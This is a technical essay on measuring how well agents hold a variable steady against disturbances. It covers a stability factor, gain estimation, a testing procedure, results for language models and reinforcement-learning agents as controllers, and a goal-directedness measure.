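New pushes for the test don't have to be different for every agent in it. Giving two agents the same pushes makes it easier to tell them apart, because a run with unusually many pushes is hard for both. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the saving for n pairs of runs:

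variance of paired difference = variance of unpaired difference − (2/n) × covariance of the two results

Suppose an investigator wants to distinguish the 0.9 agent from the perfect one using runs of 100 steps. Their variances differ by only 0.025, while the average squared distance in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.054 for the first agent and 0.040 for the second. With separate pushes, it takes about 29 runs of each agent for the difference to be twice its standard error. With the same pushes, the two results have a correlation of about 0.85, and six runs of each are enough. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 when comparing a simulated economy with and without a basic income, and notes that a negative correlation would make paired runs less precise than separate ones.

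The simulator should draw the pushes and the agent's choices from two separate streams of random numbers. With a single stream, an agent that uses one more random number than the agent it is compared with would receive different pushes from then on. Pairing does little to improve the comparison with an idle agent, because the idle agent's result depends mostly on whether the pushes happen to go in the same direction.

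### Coarse steps

In the corridor, the pushes and the agent's steps are both exactly one cell, so the agent can cancel a push completely. This is unusual. Suppose the position can take any value and the agent can move only in steps of size Δ. A step helps only if the agent is more than Δ/2 from the target, so the best it can do is stay within Δ/2 on either side. If its position is spread evenly over that range, the variance is Δ²/12. No policy can get below this floor, and the best possible score on the do-nothing baseline is

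S = 1 − 3.46 × σ_d / Δ

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the disturbance's effect. If the disturbance is half a step wide, the best possible S is −0.7. At one step it is −2.5, and at three steps −9.4. An investigator who used a small disturbance could easily take a flawless agent for a clumsy one. The disturbance should therefore be at least several steps wide. Over 100 steps in the corridor, the idle agent drifts by about 3.2 cells on average (the square root of 10.1), which is just about enough.

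Engineers who design controllers with coarse sensors and actuators plan for this floor. *Switched control for quantized feedback systems* (2017) aims to bring the system into the smallest possible region around the target and keep it there, rather than settle it exactly on the target.

An agent near the floor tends to keep switching between actions. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) describes this "chattering" in simulated spacecraft, even when the agent had 101 thrust levels to choose from. With three thrust levels, the path was smoother at a maximum thrust of 0.1 newtons than at 1 newton. Chattering weakens the correlation between single actions and the disturbance, so it is better to sum the actions before computing the correlation.

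The floor depends on how far one action moves the variable before the agent can act again, which may be much less than the gap between the agent's settings. A thruster that can only be on or off can still give half its force on average by firing half the time, and a heavy object will move almost as it would under a constant force. *Continuous-Discrete Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Control in Robotics* (2020) gives this as one reason simulated robots did as well with discrete actions as with continuous ones.

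The floor hardly matters when there are many settings. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) divide the range of each robot movement into 512 bins, so the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.06% of the range. They found that robots with these discrete actions could match or outperform those with continuous actions, and that precision did not limit the discrete ones' performance.

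### Random choices

A random policy adds its own noise. The 0.9 agent has a variance of 0.225 and the perfect agent 0.2, so about a ninth of the 0.9 agent's variance comes from the times it failed to step back. For the 0.5 agent, the share is more than half.

Many tests remove this noise by always taking the agent's most probable action. The 0.9 agent and one that steps back with probability 0.6 then both become perfect correctors with an S of −6.1 over 100 steps, although the 0.9 agent is much steadier in normal use. The test should therefore choose actions the way the agent will in practice. Taking the most probable action isn't always an improvement either. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that, in Atari games, policies with a small share of random actions tend to do better than those without.

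### The gain of a random policy

Gain is much easier to see in the average action than in a single random action, because the agent may either move or stay in the same situation. At each position, the average action is the probability of stepping right minus the probability of stepping left. The gain is the change in average action per cell of deviation. For the 0.9 agent, the average action is −0.9 at cell 1, 0 at cell 0 and +0.9 at cell −1. The gain is therefore −0.9 per cell, so on average the agent removes 90% of a one-cell deviation in one step.

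This gain applies only to small deviations. At cell 5 the agent moves by at most one cell, so it removes 18% of the deviation per step. Like the relay that Gaines describes, the agent has a lower gain for larger errors even though its rule never changes. The investigator should report the size of the deviation with every gain.

An agent's gain, unlike a person's, is easy to measure directly. The investigator puts the agent in each cell and reads the action probabilities from its network. If the network isn't accessible, the investigator can count the agent's actions instead, and 1,000 trials per cell will estimate a probability of 0.9 to within about 0.01.

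When there is only a record of ordinary runs, regressing output on the controlled variable can give the gain for this agent. The agent sees its position before it moves, so the random part of an action can't affect the position it has already seen. The same regression failed badly for the tracking run, where the hand moved the cursor at the same moment as the cursor guided the hand. Matching each of the agent's actions with the position seen before it gives a gain of 0.88, slightly below 0.9 because the agent is sometimes two cells away.

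The regression gives the right gain only if each action is paired with the position before it. If the log stores each action next to the position that resulted from it, the regression gives a gain of 0.01, and an agent that corrects nine deviations out of ten seems not to respond to its position. This happens because the log usually shows the agent at the target when it has stepped back from cell 1, and off target with no action when it has failed to step back. Even with the right timing, the regression gives the wrong gain if the random part of the policy persists from one step to the next, as it does in some agents that explore by drifting in one direction for a while.

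The covariance estimator doesn't have this weakness. It uses the push as the outside signal, as it used the computer's disturbance in the tracking task:

gain per step = −cov(action, latest push) / cov(position the agent saw, latest push)

For the 0.9 agent this is 0.178/0.2 = 0.89. The random part of the actions averages out, as the person's noise did in the tracking task. Using the wrongly timed log, which has the position after the agent's action instead of the one it saw, gives 0.178/0.022, or about 8. This makes sense as the loop gain after one step, because a loop gain of 8 leaves a ninth of the disturbance, and on average a ninth of each push remains after the agent has had one chance to act.

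Over several steps the leftover shrinks further because the agent keeps correcting. If the investigator estimates loop gain from total pushes and total actions, the result is about 45 for a run of 100 steps and ten times that for 1,000. The gain per step is better to report because it doesn't depend on run length.

Precision is less of a problem than in the tracking task, because each push in the corridor is independent of the one before. A record of 1,000 steps contains about 200 pushes, and the standard error of the gain per step is about 0.02.

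### Yes-or-no variables and categories

Some variables have no size, such as whether a gate in the corridor is open or shut. Suppose the gate should stay shut. On each step, an agent that finds it open shuts it with probability 0.9. The simulator then flips the gate, whether open or shut, with probability 0.1. In the long run, the gate is shut 89% of the time with this agent and half the time with an idle one. The best possible agent would keep it shut 90% of the time.

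The simplest score is the share of time in the goal state. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, used it with students who watched an animated display and pressed a mouse button whenever one aspect of it changed, to keep the shape a circle, for example, or the motion clockwise. The researchers left out two of the 16 students because several of their scores were below the 50% chance rate. A test of agents should include the failures, because leaving them out raises the average.

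Since the chance rate varies between tasks, it helps to put the score on a common scale:

(share with the agent − share when idle) / (best possible share − share when idle)

This is 0 for an idle agent, 1 for a perfect one, 0.98 for the gate agent, and 0.83 for an agent that shuts the gate only half the times it finds it open.

The other useful score is the recovery probability, the chance that a variable outside its goal state is back in it a given number of steps later. An open gate is shut one step later with probability 0.82 with the agent and 0.1 without it. In the corridor, the 0.9 agent gets from cell 1 to the target in one step with probability 0.73, the 0.5 agent with probability 0.45 and the idle agent with probability 0.1. The recovery probability doesn't depend on run length. When disturbances are rare, it is a better score than the share of time in the goal state. If something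 flips the gate only once in 10,000 steps, even an idle agent can have a high share for a long while.

Neither score shows whether the agent's actions depended on what it saw. Suppose the agent has a lever that always shuts the gate. If it pulls the lever on every step without looking, the gate is shut 90% of the time, which is the best possible result. The lever then works much like the iron rod behind Powers' statue. When the recorded actions are replayed against new flips, this agent's score stays at 90%, while an agent that pulls the lever only when it sees the gate open gets about 64%.

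If the lever reverses the gate instead, shutting it when open and opening it when shut, pulling it blindly is useless and the replay gives 50%. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a general rule behind this. They measure the spread of a set of states by its entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions (bits) needed to find out which state the system is in:

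H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each state. A controller that observes the system can reduce this entropy by at most as many extra bits as it has gathered, compared with the best controller that doesn't look. In their example, a controller can only leave a two-state system alone or reverse it. Without looking, it can't reduce the entropy at all, and with one bit of information it can remove all of it.

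Entropy can also replace variance when nobody knows the goal state. The idle gate has an entropy of 1 bit, and the agent reduces it to 0.5 bits. Like the stability factor, entropy doesn't show which state the agent prefers, so a gate that is open 89% of the time also has an entropy of 0.5 bits. Variance would also work for a gate, with shut as 0 and open as 1, but not for three or more unordered categories, because the result would depend on how they were numbered.

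Replacing variance with the share of time on target or the recovery probability loses information about distance. The 0.9 agent is off target 22% of the time, nearly always by one cell. An agent that was off target equally often but by ten cells would have the same share of time on target and about a hundred times the variance. The scores also separate good agents poorly. The 0.5, 0.9 and perfect agents are on target 67%, 78% and 80% of the time. Gain loses its usual meaning for a yes-or-no variable, whose deviations can't be larger or smaller. The scores can't be compared with S, so an investigator who wants to know whether an agent controls the gate better than it controls its own position would have to use the share of time on target or the recovery probability for both.

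### A procedure for testing an agent

1. Choose a variable, and write down how one action and one push change it. Check whether their effects accumulate.
2. Fix the number of steps and the starting positions, and switch off any rule that ends a run early.
3. Generate pushes that the agent didn't meet in training, from their own stream of random numbers. Make their total effect several action steps wide, and repeat the test with other sizes and speeds.
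4. Run the agent with the same method of choosing actions that it will use in practice. Record every push, every action, and the position before and after each action. Keep the runs in which it fails.
5. Calculate the observed variance about one mean for all the runs together. For a categorical variable, calculate the share of time in the goal state and the recovery probability.
6. Run an idle agent from the same starting positions, at least 1,000 times unless the idle variance can be calculated exactly. Use the result to calculate S on the do-nothing baseline.
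7. Replay the recorded actions against new pushes. If the variable is as steady as before, the agent was not responding to the pushes.
8. Find the best achievable variance, or use a strong reference controller, and divide it by the observed variance.
9. Estimate the gain per step from the latest pushes, and check it by putting the agent at several deviations and reading its action probabilities.
10. Hide the variable from the agent, for example by always telling it that it is on target. If control continues, look for another input that carries the same information.
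11. Resample whole runs to get error bars. When comparing two agents, give them the same pushes and resample the pairs.

A report of the results should include:

- the variable, its units and how the investigator measured it;
- the number of steps per run, the number of runs, and how runs start and end;
- the size, frequency and source of the pushes;
- the allowed actions, the effect of the smallest one, and whether the agent chose at random or took its most probable action;
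- the observed variance and the expected variance, as well as S;
- the baseline, including what "no action" means in that environment;
- the best achievable variance and how the investigator found it;
- the gain per step and the size of deviation to which it applies;
- for a categorical variable, the goal state, the idle share of time and the best possible share;
- error bars, with runs or pairs of runs as the unit.

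## What has been measured on trained agents

No published study appears to give a stability factor for a trained neural network. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organising low-power machines, points out that the test for the controlled variable works the same way on artificial systems as on natural ones. But researchers usually judge trained agents by reward, cost or average error. A few publish enough detail to work out how the variable would have moved without the agent's control, so a stability factor can be calculated from their results.

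### One level held, another lost

The most useful data come from *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to keep a bodily level near a target in a text simulation. On each step, the model read the current level and answered with a whole number of units to consume. Consumption raised the level, and the simulator then added a random change between −5 and +3. The model couldn't lower the level, so it had to wait when the level was too high. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps. The text feedback gave one point per unit consumed and, once the level was more than 10 units off target, a penalty of ten points per unit of deviation.

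Both models largely succeeded. The pushes average −1 with a variance of 6.7, so if the agent does nothing, the level sinks by one unit per step on average and also wanders. Over 100 steps, the level's variance would be 1,170, with 6.7 × 50.5 ≈ 337 from the wandering and 833 from the sinking. The only other number needed to calculate the stability factor S is the observed variance, which the paper doesn't give, though the raw logs are public.

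When the same models had two independent levels to control, they often held one steady and lost control of the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose print parts of several failed runs step by step, which is enough to estimate a rough stability factor. For one GPT-4o mini run, they print steps 1–5, 37–51 and 91–100. The pushes in these tables range from −6 to +4 on level A and from −7 to +5 on level B. If all whole numbers in each range are equally likely, the pushes have a mean of −1 on both levels and a variance of 10 on A and 14 on B. The printed step numbers have a mean of 54.3 and a variance of 1,070, so the expected variance of each level with an idle agent is 54.3 times the variance of one push, plus 1,070.

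| | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected variance, idle agent | 543 + 1,070 = 1,613 | 761 + 1,070 = 1,831 |
| Observed variance | 15.5 | 10,280 |
| S, do-nothing baseline | 1 − √(1,613/15.5) = −9.2 | 1 − √(1,831/10,280) = +0.58 |

In the same run, the model therefore controlled A about as well as a practised human tracker controls a cursor, but did worse on B than if it had done nothing. This is one run, and its rows were included because B went wrong, so the scores don't show how often this happens. The score for A also somewhat overstates the model's control, because an agent that consumed one unit on every step, regardless of the level of A, would cancel the sinking. Measured against that agent, the score for A is −4.9.

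The rows also give a gain of about 1 per step, the right value for a level that stays where the agent puts it. On the eight printed steps where A was below target before the model acted, the shortfalls totaled 25 units and the model consumed 25 units for A. No agent could get the variance below 10, the variance of the latest push, so the minimum-variance benchmark for A is at least 0.65.

B was one unit from its target at step 41. From step 43 to step 51 it was at least 8 units too high before each action, yet the model consumed another 46 units for it. By step 100 B was 227 units too high, and the model was losing 2,270 points per step. In another run, consumption kept growing until B was more than 10,000 units over its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have started continuing the pattern of its own recent answers. If so, its output was following its earlier output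 instead of the level of B, so the loop was open.

A test that stopped at step 40 would have found good control of both levels. For agents like these, the test has to run at least as long as the intended use, and the score for one variable is weak evidence of how well the agent controls another. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may not fail this way.

### Thermostats

Temperature is the variable that researchers have most often given to language models to control. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used language models to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a set value while a fan blew on one of them throughout. A language model proposed the heater powers, a simulation predicted their effect, and further language-model agents checked the result and asked for a new proposal if it was poor. The paper compared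 this system with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which acts on the error, its running total and its rate of change.

S is out of reach here for two reasons. Nobody ran the heaters at fixed power with the fan on, so the uncontrolled deviation is unknown. And a fan that blows steadily is a disturbance without variance, so the experiment would need a fan whose speed changed. But the ratio of two controllers' values of 1 − S doesn't depend on the baseline, because the expected spread cancels. With root-mean-square error in place of spread:

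| Controller | Setting | RMS error (°C) | (1 − S) relative to PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | hardware | 1.14 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | hardware | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| PID | simulation | 0.33 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | simulation | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | simulation | 1.27 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | simulation | 1.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | simulation | 2.45 | 0.14 |

If the PID controller had an S of −9 in the simulation, GPT-3.5 would have had about −2.3. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the two controllers' performance as similar, which is true only on the hardware. There the PID controller's error was more than three times its error in simulation, so conditions that affected both controllers probably hid most of the difference. They report one figure per controller and no repeat runs. On the hardware, the language model also took 34 seconds on average to answer, and up to 73, a delay that would limit any controller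 because the heaters stayed at their old settings in the meantime.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on a box with a heater and a fan. Once a minute for about six hours, the model read the temperature, the outside temperature and a changing set value, then chose a heater setting and whether the fan should run. Qwen-3 14B had a mean error of 0.086 °C, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11 °C if the errors are normally distributed. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o had errors below 1 °C, and two smaller models left the box several degrees too cold. Calculating S would also require a temperature record of the same box under a deliberately applied disturbance, with the heater and fan settings left unchanged. The task included no such disturbance other than the changing set value.

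The prompt also included part of the solution: what the heater and fan do, a definition of the error, and advice to use smaller settings for smaller errors, which is proportional control. In another condition, the prompt made low heater use the first priority and the set temperature the second. Mistral's error then rose to 6.5 °C, which Østensen and colleagues attributed to poor balancing of the two aims. But Mistral almost stopped using the heater, so it did follow the first priority. A large error in one variable may only mean that the agent is controlling another.

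Comparisons between learned and classical controllers on such tasks have the same gap. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compares a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a language model, and model predictive control, a classical method that plans by simulating ahead. It reports mean error in following a temperature profile, but concludes that the sensor's accuracy of ±0.5 °C makes it hard to call any of the three the best. The reinforcement-learning controller kept its fans on continuously, which gave a smoother temperature but used more energy. Part of that smoothness may have been passive. Moving air pulls the inside temperature towards the outside temperature, according to the equation that Østensen and colleagues use for their box, so the do-nothing baseline should leave the fans running. *Large Language Models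 for Control* (2025) also judges controllers by how well they follow a profile and how much they use the heater and fan.

### Stock

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take about two weeks. Stock and unfilled orders cost money, so the players have to keep stock within a range while demand disturbs it. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of 12 student cohorts, more than 100 people in total. Over 30 repetitions, the best arrangement had costs up to 80% lower than those of the student teams.

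Cost depends on both the level of the stock and how steady it is, and converting it to S would require the weekly stock record and the stock that would have resulted from orders placed without regard to demand. Some of the improvement may also not be due to the agents. The best arrangement included guardrails, and the most effective simple guardrail was a fixed budget that stopped any agent from placing a huge order. A budget limits the variable passively, as the edges of the screen did in the tracking task.

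With earlier models, the total cost of identical games varied by 13% to 46% of its mean. Long and colleagues then held the demand path fixed, so that any remaining variation had to come from the agents, and found that it grew over time and from the retailer up to the factory. Sampling each decision several times and combining the answers didn't remove this variation, which suggests a weakness in the policy itself, since averaging would have reduced the randomness of single answers. Further training on the costs of the whole chain helped most.

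*AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, defines a supply-chain measure as the ratio of demand variability between one stage and the next. A ratio above 1, the "bullwhip effect", means that orders vary more than the demand they respond to. The ratio compares the size of the output with the size of the disturbance, so it doesn't measure how steady the stock is. Suppose deliveries are immediate and weekly demand has a standard deviation of 10 crates. A shop that keeps its stock constant has to order exactly what it sold, so its ratio is 1. A shop that orders the same amount every week has a lower ratio, 0, even though its stock drifts by about 50 crates after 25 weeks.

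### What a good score leaves out

An agent can earn a high reward without having to oppose any disturbance if little goes wrong during the test. *Configuration Path Control* (2022) tested neural-network controllers that reinforcement learning had trained to similar rewards and energy use. It disturbed them with noise in the joint torques, changes in torque strength, and blows, and measured the average time before a fall over 100 trials for each result. The networks differed widely in how long they lasted. A modified controller, built from the positions each network had visited in training, lasted about four times as long in the two torque tests and twice as long under blows. Time to a fall can't be converted to S, because calculating S requires a record of body positions with and without the controller's corrections.

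Accuracy in imitating a good controller is no guarantee either. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) found that standard networks trained to copy optimal control were not consistently stable, even when they copied it closely. The reason is easy to see in a made-up case. Let the correct output for a deviation c be −c, and let the network produce

o = −c + 0.01 sin(200c)

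The error is never more than 0.01, but the slope at the target is −1 + 0.01 × 200 = +1, so the network pushes small deviations further out. Loop gain depends on the slope of the curve, which can be wrong even when its height is accurate.

Engineers can calculate a neural controller's loop gain from a linear model of the loop. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), in which language models write the weights of a network that steers a tractor, used such a model to grade a test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had to work out, among other things, how far the loop gain could be scaled before the steering became unstable. That range shows how close the loop is to instability, but even a sluggish controller can have a very wide one. The same linear model could be used to calculate the sensitivity function, which shows how much of a disturbance the steering removes.

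*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a disturbance test for language-model agents in general, but nobody had run it when the paper came out. The test would multiply the numbers that an agent's tools return by random factors with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10%. These are sensor errors, so the test would not measure how well an agent resists disturbances.

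An older study from within perceptual control theory has the same limitation. Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, built one controller by hand and used it to play *Breakout* and *Pong* without training. Its top level keeps the distance between paddle and ball at zero, and three lower levels turn that error into a direction, a paddle position and button presses. All the gains were set to 1. Its best scores over 500 episodes of each game were 862 in *Breakout* and 18 in *Pong*, compared with 401 and 21 for the neural network DQN. Its average score in *Breakout* was a little over 400.

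The scores show that controlling one well-chosen variable is enough to play both games well. They don't show that this is better than learning, because Gulrez and Mansell supplied the variable, the levels and a program that located the ball, all of which DQN had to learn from the screen. They also don't show how strongly the controller held the distance between paddle and ball. Suppose that the paddle reaches 8 pixels to either side of its centre and that the ball's sideways position has a standard deviation of 40. If one player keeps the distance to a standard deviation of 1 pixel and another to 2, both return practically every ball and get the same score, but S is −39 for the first and −19 for the second. Recording the positions of the ball and paddle on every frame would have been enough to calculate S.

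The score in *Breakout* depends on the bricks broken, not on the distance between paddle and ball, but a player who controls that distance does well. A trained network might control it too, and we could only find out by testing the distance itself.

### Predicting actions from a goal

A different approach is to ask how well a goal predicts what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The investigator chooses a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success that an agent could have, there is a policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. MEG takes whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actions and compares it with guessing:

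MEG = average of Σ [ln π(action) − ln(1/number of actions)]

where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took, and the sum runs over all its decisions. Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right at random and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, guessing has ln ½ = −0.69, and MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

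MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid where an agent walks to a goal past a cliff and wind carries it an extra square with probability 0.3. The best policy scored 37.8. When they replaced its action with a random one 10% of the time, the score fell to 2.4, and at 50% it fell to 0.2. By contrast, a corridor agent that fails to step back one time in ten loses very little of its S. The score on the grid probably fell so steeply because a goal-seeking policy should avoid the most harmful mistakes most, while random actions near a cliff are chosen regardless of harm. Widening the goal from one square to three also lowered the best policy's score, to 16.8, because more policies reach an easier goal by accident. S behaves the same way when a variable would hardly have moved without control.

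The case for MEG is strongest when an agent pursues an end state. A mouse that always reaches the cheese finishes on the left half the time and on the right half the time, as does a mouse that wanders at random. The variance of their final positions is the same, so S is 0 for the successful mouse. The distance between mouse and cheese would give a very strong score, but the experimenter has to think of measuring it. Many end states, such as a finished program, have no obvious quantity that stays steady.

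MEG needs a list of candidate goals, and S likewise needs a candidate variable. MacDermott and colleagues say that the MEG score depends heavily on which variables the investigator includes. It may be misleadingly low if the important variable is missing, and any agent that acts without randomness can get the maximum if its own actions count as outcomes. MEG has some advantage over S because a neural network can automatically search through utility functions of the chosen variables. On the grid, this search gave 26.1 for the policy with 10% random actions, compared with 2.4 for the official reward. However, the search is only guaranteed to find a lower bound, and the investigator must be able to run many policies in the agent's environment.

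The more serious objection is that MEG doesn't show whether an agent resists disturbance. Of the two agents whose lever always shuts the gate, one pulls it blindly on every step and the other pulls it only when it sees the gate open. The goal of a shut gate predicts a pull only when the gate is open, because pulling makes no difference when it is already shut. Both agents find the gate open on a tenth of the steps and pull each time, so both score 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 per step. Replaying their actions against new flips does tell them apart, because only the blind agent's actions would still shut the gate every time.

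MEG also gives the same score whether an agent reliably brings a variable to a value or reliably drives it away, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this. They also warn that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. They suggest that measuring under interventions might help separate true goals from accidental ones. Powers does something similar by disturbing a variable.

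*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) changes what a language model is shown before it chooses one of six actions. The right choice depends on one piece of information in the prompt. Qwen2.5 32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with that information and 3.7% without it. This kind of test would distinguish the two gate agents, and it serves the same purpose as the sensing check in Powers' procedure. But each trial is a single choice whose result is never fed back into the prompt, so there is no loop and no variable for the agent to hold steady.

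End states can be disturbed too. If the cheese moves to the other side after the mouse has set off, a mouse that is after the cheese should turn round, while one that is repeating a habit will carry on. The share of runs in which the mouse still reaches the cheese, compared with the share for a mouse that replays its original steps, measures resistance to disturbance without requiring a steady variable.
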